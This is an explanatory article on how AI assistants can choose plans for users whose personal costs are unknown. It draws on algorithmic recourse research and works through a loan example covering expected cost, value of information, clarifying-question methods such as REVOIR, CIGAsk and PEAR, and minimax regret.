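# How AI assistants should propose plans when they do not know what users find costly

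## Recommending a plan without knowing what it costs the person

People ask AI assistants for plans, such as how to get fit, arrange a trip or qualify for a loan. A plan here means one or more actions that lead to a goal. People normally state the goal, but they seldom say how much effort, time, money or worry each action would involve for them. Researchers in several fields have worked on how the assistant should respond without that information, and they disagree.

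More data about a person does not necessarily show how hard a plan would be for them. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) describes a borrower whom a lender has turned down. A program might advise the borrower to cut monthly expenses based on the lender's profile, but this borrower has recently fallen seriously ill, and the expenses are medical bills. A second applicant with an identical profile might spend the same money on restaurants and be able to stop immediately.

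People also differ in whether they can wait. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes an applicant who could get credit either by earning $5,000 more a year or by staying in the same job for six more months. Waiting is better if the raise would take six months of gruelling work, but an applicant who needs the credit now and has been offered a better-paid job should take the job. Travellers' preferences can differ too. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents. Two of the travellers were each returning to a city they had visited before, and an AI tool recommended familiar places. They reacted in opposite ways because one wanted to see the old places again and the other wanted to avoid them.

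When people write to an assistant, they leave out most of what would make a plan hard on them. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) give the example of someone who asks, "Should I take this job offer?" The person may have slept badly for days, have a partner who has just lost a job, or have a child who dreads changing schools, but the assistant sees only the question. Trying to find out everything could raise the privacy problem that Barocas and colleagues describe for lenders. To fit its advice to an applicant's life, a lender would need to know about their health, family and plans to study, and collecting this would invade the privacy of the person whose autonomy the advice was supposed to serve. They grant that people tell lawyers private facts without feeling any less free, but a lawyer has a duty to act in the client's interest and a lender does not.

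Some evidence suggests that not knowing the user's preferences matters more here than any lack of skill at searching for a good option. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested five language models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as shopping agents for simulated users. The models scored highly when they were given the user's full preferences, but none scored as highly when it had to learn them through conversation.

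### Limits, costs and risk

When people say something is hard for them, they may mean that they cannot do it or must not accept it, which is a hard constraint, or that they could do it but would rather not, which is a cost. An assistant that confuses the two will give bad advice. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a dinner for a guest who is sensitive to gluten, where avoiding gluten is a strict rule and the choice between spaghetti, linguine and penne is a preference. People do not always know their own hard constraints. One travel agent whom Sun and colleagues interviewed had clients who asked for a trip to the Maldives with four days to spare, not realising how much of that time the flights would take.

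The same distinction applies to a loan applicant's circumstances. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) separate what a given person can change at all from what that person finds more or less difficult to change. A single item can have both a limit and a level of difficulty. Their example is a person who can easily raise their income, but by no more than 10%, and who could raise their savings by 50%, but only with great effort.

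A hard constraint is often represented mathematically as an infinite cost, which rules a plan out whatever its other merits. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) sets out this convention. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) deliberately blurs the line between constraints and costs by giving each person a budget, defined as the most they are willing and able to bear. Combining "will not" and "cannot" in one number makes computation easier but is less convenient for an adviser, because a person may go over a budget if they merely dislike doing so.

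Risk tolerance is how much uncertainty about the outcome a person can bear. Refinancing replaces existing debts with a new loan on different terms, which may lower monthly payments, or raise them if interest rates rise. Two borrowers can agree on the odds and the sums involved and still choose differently because only one has savings to fall back on. Uncertainty about a plan's outcome is separate from the assistant's uncertainty about what the person is like, which would remain even if every plan had a guaranteed result.

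### Algorithmic recourse and its single cost function

Much of the mathematics for this problem comes from research on algorithmic recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to reverse an unfavourable automated decision, such as a refused loan. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) present a program they built that gives this advice as a list of alternatives. In one invented example, an applicant could be approved by going from five credit cards to three, or by paying a debt of $3,250 down to $1,000.

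The program finds the actions open to the applicant that would turn the refusal into an approval, and picks the least burdensome. This last step requires a cost function, a rule that scores how burdensome each action or plan is for a particular person, but the early work used the same rule for everybody.

The simplest approach treats cost as distance. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal explanation of a decision as one that changes the person's recorded values as little as possible. To compare a change in income with a change in years of employment, its method divides each change by how widely that value varies across the population and adds the results. Ustun and colleagues use percentiles instead, so moving from the median income to the 55th percentile is a shift of five points. By default, they treat a shift of one percentile as equally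 hard for every recorded value, though an expert can adjust the weights. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers and described the cost measures in use as ad hoc, chosen because they were intuitive or practical.

There were decent reasons for the shortcut. A lender holds applicants' records but has no data on what each of them finds difficult. As De Toni and colleagues note, most people face a decision of this kind only a few times in their lives, so there is no history of choices from which to learn their preferences. Ustun and colleagues also wanted to audit lending models as well as advise applicants, and an audit like theirs needs the same measure of difficulty for everyone. They compared a credit model trained on people of all ages with one trained without anyone under 35. To be approved, the median young adult had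 to shift some item in their file by at least 14 percentiles under the first model and at least 66 under the second.

A cost measure that works for comparing models can still be a poor basis for advising one applicant. Barocas and colleagues observe that a lender that sets its scales from its own data might equate an extra year in a job with $5,000 of income, while a competitor using different data might equate it with $10,000. The two lenders could then recommend different plans to the same person. Beretta points out that when cost is measured as distance, advice to earn $700 more a month has the same cost for someone who earns $8,000 as for someone who earns $1,200. Percentiles fix this by taking the starting point into account, but they still assign the same cost to two people who both earn $1,200, even if one of them looks after a relative every evening and has less time to earn more.

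The shared cost function is still common. *From Search To Sampling* (2025) uses plain distance. *Follow the Herd* (2026) estimates costs from records of how people actually changed over time, assuming that a change many people in a given situation make is probably a low-cost one. This is better grounded than distance, but it still assigns the same cost to two applicants with the same record. Early evidence on how well such measures match people's choices is discouraging. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) found that neither plain distance nor a fixed set of weights fitted real participants' choices well.

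### Costs as something to be uncertain about

*Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions* (Yadav, Hase and Bansal, 2021) replaces the shared cost function with a separate one for each person, which is hidden from the program. Each function rates every change from 0 (no cost) to 1 (as hard as a change can be), or infinity if the change is impossible. Because the person's true function is unknown, the program works with many plausible ones.

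A simpler way to do this is to use a few cost profiles. A cost profile describes a type of person, such as someone short of time, by what they find costly. The assistant's prior over costs is the set of probabilities it assigns to the profiles before it learns anything from the user. It can then compute a plan's expected cost by averaging the plan's cost over the profiles, weighted by their probabilities.

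Suppose a lender has refused someone a loan, and any one of four plans would get the application approved: (A) working extra shifts, (B) cutting spending sharply, (C) refinancing existing debts at some risk, or (D) combining several small steps. The costs below are invented and run from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The assistant assigns a 50% probability to the applicant being short of time, and smaller probabilities to their being short of money or averse to risk.

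| Plan | Time-poor (probability 0.5) | Money-tight (0.3) | Risk-averse (0.2) | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: extra shifts | 9 | 2 | 3 | 5.7 |
| B: cut spending hard | 2 | 9 | 4 | 4.5 |
| C: refinance, with some risk | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5.0 |
| D: mix of small steps | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The expected cost is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.7 for plan A and 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.5 for plan B. If the assistant must make a single guess and wants the lowest expected cost, it should recommend B. But B is a very bad plan for three applicants in ten, because it tells them to spend less when they have no slack in their budget.

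Regret is the cost of the recommended plan minus the cost of the plan that would have been best for that person. De Toni and colleagues use the same definition and calculate both costs from the person's true preferences, not the program's estimate of them. A time-poor applicant who receives plan B has a regret of 0, because no other plan on the list would have cost them less. A risk-averse applicant has a regret of 1, because B costs them 4 and A would have cost them 3. For the money-tight applicant, the regret is 9 − 2 = 7. The probability-weighted average regret of recommending B is 2.3. The plan with the lowest expected cost always has the lowest average regret too, because the cost of each person's best plan is the same whatever the assistant recommends.

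B's lead depends heavily on the prior. If the time-poor probability were 0.42 instead of 0.5, and the money-tight probability were 0.38 to match, B's expected cost would rise to 5.06, above the 5.0 of both C and D. An assistant would need to know its users well to be sure of the difference between 0.50 and 0.42. The averaging also assumes that a 9 is the same burden for each type of person, which nobody can check from the numbers.

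Hard constraints do not fit into an average. In the table, every plan is possible for everyone. Suppose instead that the money-tight applicant is the one with the medical bills and cannot cut spending, so the 9 becomes infinity. The expected cost of B is then infinite, even if only one applicant in a thousand is in that position. Choosing by expected cost would therefore rule out any plan that is impossible for somebody, and with enough kinds of people that could mean every plan on the list. An assistant has to handle "cannot" separately from "would rather not", for instance by finding out which plans are possible before comparing their costs.

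### Four ways to respond

The assistant can ask the applicant a clarifying question about something the request left out, such as whether they have free evenings, and recommend a plan only after getting the answer. It can hedge by recommending one plan that is acceptable under many cost profiles, such as D, which has a cost of 5 for everyone. It can show an option set, a small group of alternative plans such as A and B, and let the applicant choose. Or it can propose B at once and revise it after a correction, which is anything the applicant says to change the proposal after seeing it.

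## The case for asking before proposing

An assistant can compare thousands of plans in the time it takes a person to read one, but comparing them won't reveal whether a loan applicant has free evenings. The applicant knows and could say so in a few seconds. The borrower with medical bills whom De Toni and colleagues describe has the same file as the one who eats out, so even a better algorithm would give both the same advice, but the assistant could tell them apart by asking one question.

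A question also takes only seconds, while a person who follows the wrong plan may work extra shifts for months or take on a debt they cannot easily get out of. Even a question that changes the plan for one applicant in ten can therefore be worth asking. Each question still adds to the person's burden, so an assistant needs a way to tell which ones to ask, and decision theorists worked one out in the 1960s.

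### What an answer is worth

The value of information of a question is how much the assistant can expect the answer to improve the final plan, before subtracting the cost of asking. To calculate it, the assistant takes each possible answer in turn, works out what it would then believe about the person, and finds the plan with the lowest expected cost under those beliefs. It averages these costs, giving more weight to the likelier answers, and compares the result with the best it can do without asking:

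*value of a question = lowest expected cost now − average lowest expected cost after the answer*

In the loan example, the assistant's best choice without asking is plan B, cutting spending hard, with an expected cost of 4.5. Suppose it asks, "Is time your tightest constraint?" The half of applicants who are time-poor will say yes, and plan B costs them 2. The other half will say no, which leaves a 60% chance that the applicant is money-tight and a 40% chance that they are risk-averse. For this group, the expected cost of plan B is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.0, while that of plan A, working extra shifts, is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, the lowest on the list. With the question, the overall expected cost is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 2.2.

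The question is therefore worth 4.5 − 2.2 = 2.3 points, and the assistant should ask it if the burden of answering is smaller than that. Carrying out all of plan B is a 2-point burden for a time-poor applicant, and answering yes or no once is very unlikely to be a greater burden than months of spending cuts.

The value of asking falls as the assistant becomes surer of its guess. If it had started with a 90% probability that the applicant was time-poor, and had split the remaining 10% between the other two profiles in the same proportions as before, plan B would have an expected cost of 2.5 without the question and the answer would lower that to 2.04, so asking would be worth 0.46. Hard constraints raise the value of asking. If money-tight applicants cannot cut their spending at all, the assistant cannot recommend B to someone it knows nothing about, and its best remaining choices have an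 expected cost of 5.0. Asking lets it recommend B to the people who can use it, which raises the question's value to 2.8.

If we ignore the burden of asking, the value of information is never negative. An answer can't make the plan worse in expectation, because the assistant can still recommend the plan it would have recommended without asking. The proof relies on the assistant interpreting the answer correctly and knowing how often people give each reply. An assistant that reads too much into a careless "yes" can end up with a worse plan than if it had never asked.

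### Uncertainty that makes no difference to the plan

A popular alternative is to ask the question with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in the assistant's uncertainty about the user. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The table compares the two measures for questions the assistant could ask the loan applicant. The assistant asks the last question only if the applicant has already said that time is not their tightest constraint.

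| Question | Uncertainty removed (bits) | Expected cost after the answer | Value of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is time your tightest constraint? | 1.00 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Is money your tightest constraint? | 0.88 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Is avoiding risk your main concern? | 0.72 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| (After "no" to time) Is it money or risk? | 0.97 | 2.4 | 0 |

After a "no" to the question about time, the assistant considers the applicant nearly equally likely to be money-tight or risk-averse. Asking which would be the next step if the goal were to reduce uncertainty, but the question has no value here because the assistant would recommend plan A either way. Plan A has a cost of 2 for a money-tight applicant and 3 for a risk-averse one, and no other plan on the list has a lower cost for either.

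The two measures rank the first three questions in the same order, which helps to explain why information gain often works tolerably well. But the money question removes only about a fifth more uncertainty than the risk question and is worth three times as much. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) argue that information gain is often easier to compute in recommender systems, but that often only a small part of the information gathered bears on the recommendation. They instead use the value of information to choose the next question and to judge when to stop asking.

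### Estimating the value of a question in conversation

The loan example has three profiles and four plans, but someone talking to an assistant could want almost anything. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that uses a language model to make the same comparison for requests in ordinary language.

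REVOIR first generates several guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far. These weights correspond to the probabilities in the loan example. It then drafts some clarifying questions. For each question and each guess, it has the language model write the answer that a user with that intent would give. It revises the weights based on this simulated answer, writes a new response to the original request, and scores how well that response would serve the user. The value of asking a question is the average score minus a penalty for the effort of reading the question and writing the answer.

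The value of acting is the score of the best response REVOIR could give immediately, minus any penalty for that response. If the user will be able to correct a bad response, REVOIR adds the expected gain from the correction. It asks its best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise it acts. After a real answer, it repeats the whole procedure.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a text simulation of a home in which the assistant has to make breakfast for someone with particular preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. A language model simulated the user, and the score was the share of that user's preferences that the finished breakfast satisfied. REVOIR's main competitor was a fine-tuned model, one given extra training for this task. The ranges below cover both users included in the fine-tuned model's training and users new to it.

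| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 43–44% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR without example users | 50–52% | 2 |
| REVOIR with example users | 56–59% | 2 |
| Knows every preference in advance | 65.5% | 0 |

The best version of REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more of the preferences than the fine-tuned model and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat the assistant that always asked by about 6 points. REVOIR stopped after two questions because it estimated that a third would add little benefit. The penalty for asking was not the reason, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had set it close to zero.

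REVOIR beat the assistant that always asked only when it had a set of users' preference profiles to refer to. It satisfied 59% when the set included the profile of the user it was serving, and 56% when that profile was missing. Without any profiles, it matched the assistant that always asked while asking an eleventh as many questions. REVOIR did well when it gave each possible preference, such as butter over oil, its own probability, but when it weighed whole sets of preferences and had no profiles, it satisfied only 33 to 36%, about the same as a language model with an ordinary prompt.

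A second test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed several times. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR, which chose questions to improve the answer, with a version that chose them for information gain. With a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and users unable to correct the answer, REVOIR reached its best correctness score of 0.55 after an average of 5.6 questions. The information-gain version asked as many as nine and never reached 0.54. The difference in correctness is slight, so the main practical advantage of REVOIR's approach was that users had fewer questions to answer.

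Longer reasoning does not seem to make a model better at noticing when it needs to ask. In the same test, GPT-5.4-mini with an ordinary prompt that left it free to ask or answer asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues saw similar trends in other reasoning models. They suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether they had understood the request.

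On the factual questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it simply answered than when it used any of the questioning methods, because it listed the actors from several productions at once and the scoring did not penalise length. This is some evidence against asking first, but it may not carry over to plans, because comparing four ways of qualifying for a loan takes more work than picking the right actor out of a list.

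REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful in combination. Suppose a weekend job would cost the applicant 1 point if they are free on Saturdays and their employer allows second jobs, and 10 points otherwise, while the best alternative costs 4.5. If each condition independently has an even chance of being true, a "yes" to either question alone lowers the job's expected cost only to 5.5. The assistant would still recommend the alternative, so it would value each question at zero. But asking both questions has a one in four chance of showing that the job would cost 3.5 points less than the alternative. Looking further ahead would solve this, but the number of possible conversations grows so quickly that exact calculation is impractical.

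### Asking people to choose between plans

Many people would struggle to say how much harder changing jobs would be for them than paying off a credit card. They may find it easier to choose between two complete plans. De Toni and colleagues built PEAR, an algorithmic recourse program that uses such choices to learn how hard different changes are for a person.

PEAR starts with a prior over cost weights, which are numbers for how hard each kind of change is for the person. The cost of an action is the size of the change multiplied by its weight, plus an adjustment for the person's situation, since a manager may find it easier to get a raise than a junior employee does. In each round, PEAR shows the person two or four plans that would all reverse the decision, and the person picks the one they prefer. If they choose spending cuts over extra shifts, PEAR uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula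 for updating probabilities on new evidence, to raise the probability of the weights that make spending cuts the lower-cost plan. It selects the plans so that the person's favourite among them is likely to suit them well, and the choice between such plans turns out to be informative about the weights too. After up to ten rounds, PEAR averages the possible weights according to their updated probabilities and searches for a final plan with a low cost under that average.

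De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on two sets of records, Adult, where a model predicts people's incomes, and GiveMeSomeCredit, where a model makes lending decisions. All the users were simulated. One type always chose the plan with the lowest cost to them. The other usually did, but made mistakes, most often when plans were close in cost. In the table, a regret of 0 means PEAR did as well as if it had known the person's true costs, and 1 means it did no better than when it relied on the average person's costs. Plan costs are in arbitrary units. The last two rows show rival programs that asked no questions.

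| After ten rounds | Adult | GiveMeSomeCredit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regret, four plans per round, no mistakes | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Regret, two plans per round, with mistakes | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Cost of PEAR's plan, no mistakes | 142 | 96 |
| Cost of PEAR's plan, with mistakes | 147 | 100 |
| Cost of FARE's plan | 286 | 162 |
| Cost of CSCF's plan | 154 | 101 |

Under the best conditions, ten choices removed 85 to 91% of the regret. When users chose between two plans per round and made mistakes, ten choices removed 55 to 60%. Compared with FARE, PEAR roughly halved the cost on the Adult dataset and cut it by about 40% on the GiveMeSomeCredit dataset. FARE is an earlier program, by some of the same researchers, that searches for short plans.

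PEAR found a successful plan for 100% of people on Adult and 89% on GiveMeSomeCredit, compared with 78% and 57% for CSCF. CSCF's plans cost only slightly more than PEAR's on average, but the averages leave out everyone for whom a program found no plan. People far from approval were harder to help. On GiveMeSomeCredit, PEAR found a plan for 58% of them, at an average cost of 252 with no mistakes and 262 with mistakes.

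These tests favored PEAR in one respect, because De Toni and colleagues drew the simulated users' weights from a mixture of six bell curves, the same form they gave PEAR's prior. The program therefore started with a suitable assumption about how people differ. They acknowledge that recourse methods still need testing on real users, but say this is hard to arrange because participants would have to feel that a machine had treated them unfairly in something important to their lives.

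### Training models to ask

REVOIR leaves the language model unchanged and redoes its calculations at every turn. With Llama-3.1-8B, it used about 11,000 to 22,000 tokens (pieces of text) per request, compared with 2,600 for an ordinary prompt. If training could teach a model to judge questions well, the model could ask them without these calculations.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from a score for each. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two scores to the usual one for a correct final answer. The first depends on when the model asks. It gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear request. The second depends on how useful the question was. A copy of the model that does not change during training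 estimates how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply, and the more the reply raises that probability, the higher the score. Li and colleagues call this counterfactual information gain. It counts only information about the correct answer, so it is closer to value of information than to the general reduction of uncertainty that Vendrov and colleagues criticise.

One of their examples shows why the second score is useful. A user asks for the amount of an "operating loss carryforward", and the company's accounts give figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, received only a rephrasing of the original question, and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

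The main test consisted of 1,952 questions about financial documents, with GPT-4o playing the user. The trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.795 for the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. Before reinforcement learning, when it had only imitated examples of good conversations, it scored 0.581 and never asked anything. Instructing the model to ask every time led to a score of 0.177, compared with 0.312 when it answered directly. Without CIGAsk's extra score for when to ask, the model asked about only 17% of ambiguous requests. Without the extra score for usefulness, it asked about 76% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

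With both scores, the model asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so in a hundred requests the model would ask about roughly 14 that needed a question and 22 that did not. The rate of unnecessary questions seems to depend on the model, because Gemma-2-9B, given the same training, asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones.

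In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users have limited patience. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between one and fifteen details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, had to recover the missing details by questioning a simulated user, who knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The researchers trained one version of the assistant with patient users, who answered every question, and another with impatient users, who could stop at any point.

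When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail and the user was patient, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details, the patient-trained version 78.2% and the impatient-trained version 76.4%. When the assistant could not ask questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the patient-trained version 13.6%, so training had improved the assistant's questions but not its guesses.

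The trained assistants were worse at deciding when they had asked enough. In another test, they could ask up to twice as many questions as there were missing details, or stop earlier. With patient users, the patient-trained version asked 1.9 fewer questions on average than when it had a fixed number to ask, and the impatient-trained version asked 4.8 fewer. Across both kinds of user, letting the assistants choose when to stop lowered the share of details they recovered by 7 to 13 percentage points. This is probably because they always had a set number of questions during training and never had to decide when to stop.

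Training with impatient users did not help even when the users were impatient. When users could break off at any point, the version trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details with a fixed number of questions, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users. The results give no sign that training with impatient users taught the model to ask its most valuable questions first.

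### Do the gains depend on obliging simulated users?

Most of the users in these studies were programs with fully specified preferences, which they could report whenever the assistant asked. A real person who needs a loan may never have considered whether they would rather work on Saturdays or give up their car. If the gains from asking depend on complete and accurate answers, they may shrink or disappear with real people.

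Pranav M R and colleagues also gathered some direct evidence from real people in a preregistered study, meaning that they recorded their plans in advance. They analysed results from 76 participants. In each of six rounds, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image that would match it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to fifteen. Half the rounds used the untrained model and half used the patient-trained version.

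The trained assistant's questions improved the similarity between the image and the photograph by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With the trained assistant, participants answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. But each question and answer was longer, so they read and wrote more words in total. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people may stop answering once they feel they have conveyed enough, which their simulated impatient users could not do.

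So a model can learn to ask good questions from simulated users and use that skill with real ones. But the participants had the photograph in front of them throughout, so they could answer almost any question by looking. Nobody can check the burden of six months of extra shifts that way. The study shows that people leave out things they know and that good questions bring them out, but it cannot show that people know how much of a burden a plan would be.

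Tests with less helpful simulated users had mixed results. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made their simulated user brush off one question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers of the methods compared when it had only one chance to answer. They also asked nine people to read conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Most conversations were judged by a single reader. The human and simulated verdicts matched in 72 of 89 cases, but the readers accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected.

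Wrong replies hurt CIGAsk more than unhelpful ones did. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model as the simulated user, the share of ambiguous requests that CIGAsk asked about fell from 87% to 46%, and its accuracy score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. They checked eight of the smaller model's replies by hand, and only one matched what the user was supposed to want. A user who is wrong this often is an extreme case, but the result shows that the quality of the replies a method learns from limits how well it can learn to ask.

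Suppose that some applicants in the loan example give the wrong answer about time, and that the assistant knows how often this happens and allows for it. If one answer in ten is wrong, the value of the question falls from 2.3 to 1.7 points. At one in five it is 1.1, about half the original, and at two in five it is zero, because neither answer is then reliable enough to justify abandoning plan B. It can therefore be well worth asking people what they find costly, even if they often misjudge it.

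How accurately people answer probably depends on what the assistant asks. To answer "How hard would extra shifts be for you, from 0 to 10?", an applicant has to make a prediction about future months. Most people already know the answers to "Do you already work evenings?" and "Do you have savings to fall back on?", and those answers would still help the assistant tell an applicant who is short of time from one who cannot afford a financial risk.

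## The case for one plan that is acceptable under many cost profiles

A question helps only if the person can answer it and is willing to. Someone using their phone between shifts at two jobs to find out why a lender refused them may give up at the first question. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) observe in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* that users often lack the ability or patience to describe their preferences in full before they need a recommendation. The assistant can also hedge by showing several plans, but then the person has to compare them.

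On this view, the assistant should accept that it does not know what the person finds costly and give a single plan that is rarely very bad. In the loan example, that plan is D, the mix of small steps, which has a cost of 5 under every profile.

### Three rules for choosing the plan

The assistant can choose the plan with the lowest expected cost, as in the earlier calculations. It can instead choose the plan with the lowest worst-case cost, which is the highest cost a plan has under any profile. Or it can apply minimax regret and choose the plan whose largest regret under any profile is smallest.

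Plan B is best for a time-poor applicant, with a cost of 2. Plan A is best for a money-tight applicant, with a cost of 2, and for a risk-averse applicant, with a cost of 3. Plan D has a cost of 5 for each applicant, and subtracting the best plan's cost gives regrets of 3, 3 and 2, respectively.

| Plan | Expected cost | Worst-case cost | Regret if time-poor | Regret if money-tight | Regret if risk-averse | Largest regret |
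| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: extra shifts | 5.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| B: cut spending hard | **4.5** | 9 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| C: refinance, with some risk | 5.0 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| D: mix of small steps | 5.0 | **5** | 3 | 3 | 2 | **3** |

Plan B has the lowest expected cost, but D is the best plan under the other two rules. Choosing D over B adds half a point to the average cost and lowers the worst-case cost from 9 to 5.

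Minimizing expected cost requires a prior and also treats harm as proportional to regret, so a regret of 7 for one person is as bad as a regret of 1 for seven people. That is doubtful if a person who gets a 9-point plan gives up and never gets the loan. One way to give large regrets more weight is to square each one before averaging. D then has the lowest average of the four plans, at 8.0, compared with 14.9 for B. An assistant can therefore have good reason to hedge even when it trusts its prior.

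The worst-case rule ignores how probable each profile is, so adding any profile to the list can change which plan it chooses. Suppose the assistant adds a fourth profile, a person recovering from an illness, for whom plan B has a cost of 9 and every other plan a cost of 10. The worst-case cost of D is now 10 and that of B is still 9, so the rule switches from D to B. The switch lowers the cost for the ill person from 10 to 9 but raises it for the applicant who is short of money from 5 to 9.

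Minimax regret would still select D, because D's burden on the ill person is only one point higher than the best plan's. This rule also ignores probabilities, but it counts only the burden that a better recommendation would have avoided. Whatever the true mix of applicants, the average regret of recommending D cannot exceed 3, while the average regret of recommending B would reach 7 if every applicant were money-tight. Both figures depend on the burden scores in the table, which the assistant also had to guess.

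Under minimax regret, adding a plan the assistant would never recommend can change which plan it does recommend. Suppose there are two profiles and two plans. The first plan costs a time-poor person 5 and a money-tight person 3, and the second costs them 3 and 6. The plans' largest regrets are 2 and 3, so the assistant recommends the first. Now add a third plan that costs the time-poor person nothing and the money-tight person 10. The first plan's largest regret rises to 5, the second's stays at 3, and the third's is 7. The assistant now recommends the second plan, even though the costs of the first two are the same as before.

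### Where minimax regret came from

Boutilier and colleagues credit minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed it for people unsure about the state of the world. By their account, he could not give a categorical defence of it. They apply it instead to a program's uncertainty about what its user wants. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) had already used it to choose which questions to ask users.

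Boutilier and colleagues argue that a sensible prior over the preferences of a wide range of users is hard to construct, while upper and lower limits on those preferences are much easier to obtain. This is their reply to the usual criticism that the rule is too cautious and that a decision-maker might as well use estimated probabilities. They add that a recommendation that is nearly optimal on average is "cold comfort" to a person for whom it is far from optimal. In procurement, for example, clients wanted a guarantee about how much they might overspend, even when overspending was unlikely.

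They meant the rule to be used alongside questions. Their program finds the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, and if that regret is still too high, it asks a question and calculates again. Asking about the current recommendation, or about the rival option that would make it look worst, worked most reliably. Asking about whatever was most uncertain worked much less well, partly because some of those questions were about combinations that no available product offered.

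Boutilier and colleagues tested this on a car-rental problem with 150 numbers describing a user's preferences. The simulated users had randomly drawn preferences and answered every question correctly. The researchers set the starting limits so that the best hedge could fall short of the ideal car by about 18%. After 80 questions, the possible shortfall was under 2%. In a house-buying problem, it dropped from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions.

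Hardly any loan applicant would answer 80 questions. Without their answers, the program could still identify the safest option, but the possible loss was 18% for a car and 40% for a house. Minimax regret finds the best plan given what the assistant knows, but that plan may not be good if the assistant knows very little.

### Hedging after a few answers

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation*, combine hedging with a much smaller number of questions. Their program, ReAP, gives advice on reversing an automated decision. It assumes that a person's cost function has the form

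*cost = (x − x₀)ᵀ A (x − x₀)*

where x₀ is the person's current record, x is the record they would have after carrying out the plan, and A is a cost matrix, a grid of numbers particular to that person. If the plan changes only spending (by s) and working hours (by h), this comes to *as² + bh² + 2csh*. The numbers a and b give the difficulty of each change alone, and c describes how they interact. If c is positive, making both changes together is harder than the two separate costs would suggest.

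ReAP keeps a confidence set, which contains every matrix consistent with the person's answers so far, and does not assign probabilities to these matrices. In each question, the person sees two records that the lender's model would approve and says which they would rather work towards, or that they are indifferent. Suppose one option changes only spending and the other changes only hours, each by one unit. If the person prefers to cut spending, their answer implies that a is no larger than b, so ReAP discards the matrices in which a exceeds b by more than a small margin for error.

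To pick the next question, ReAP finds the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the confidence set. It then looks for a pair of plans for which the boundary between the matrices under which one plan is better and those under which the other is better passes as close as possible to that centre. Either answer should remove a large part of the set. Comparing every pair would take too long, so ReAP sorts the plans by their cost at the centre and considers only neighbours in that order. These are also the pairs for which the person's answer is hardest to predict.

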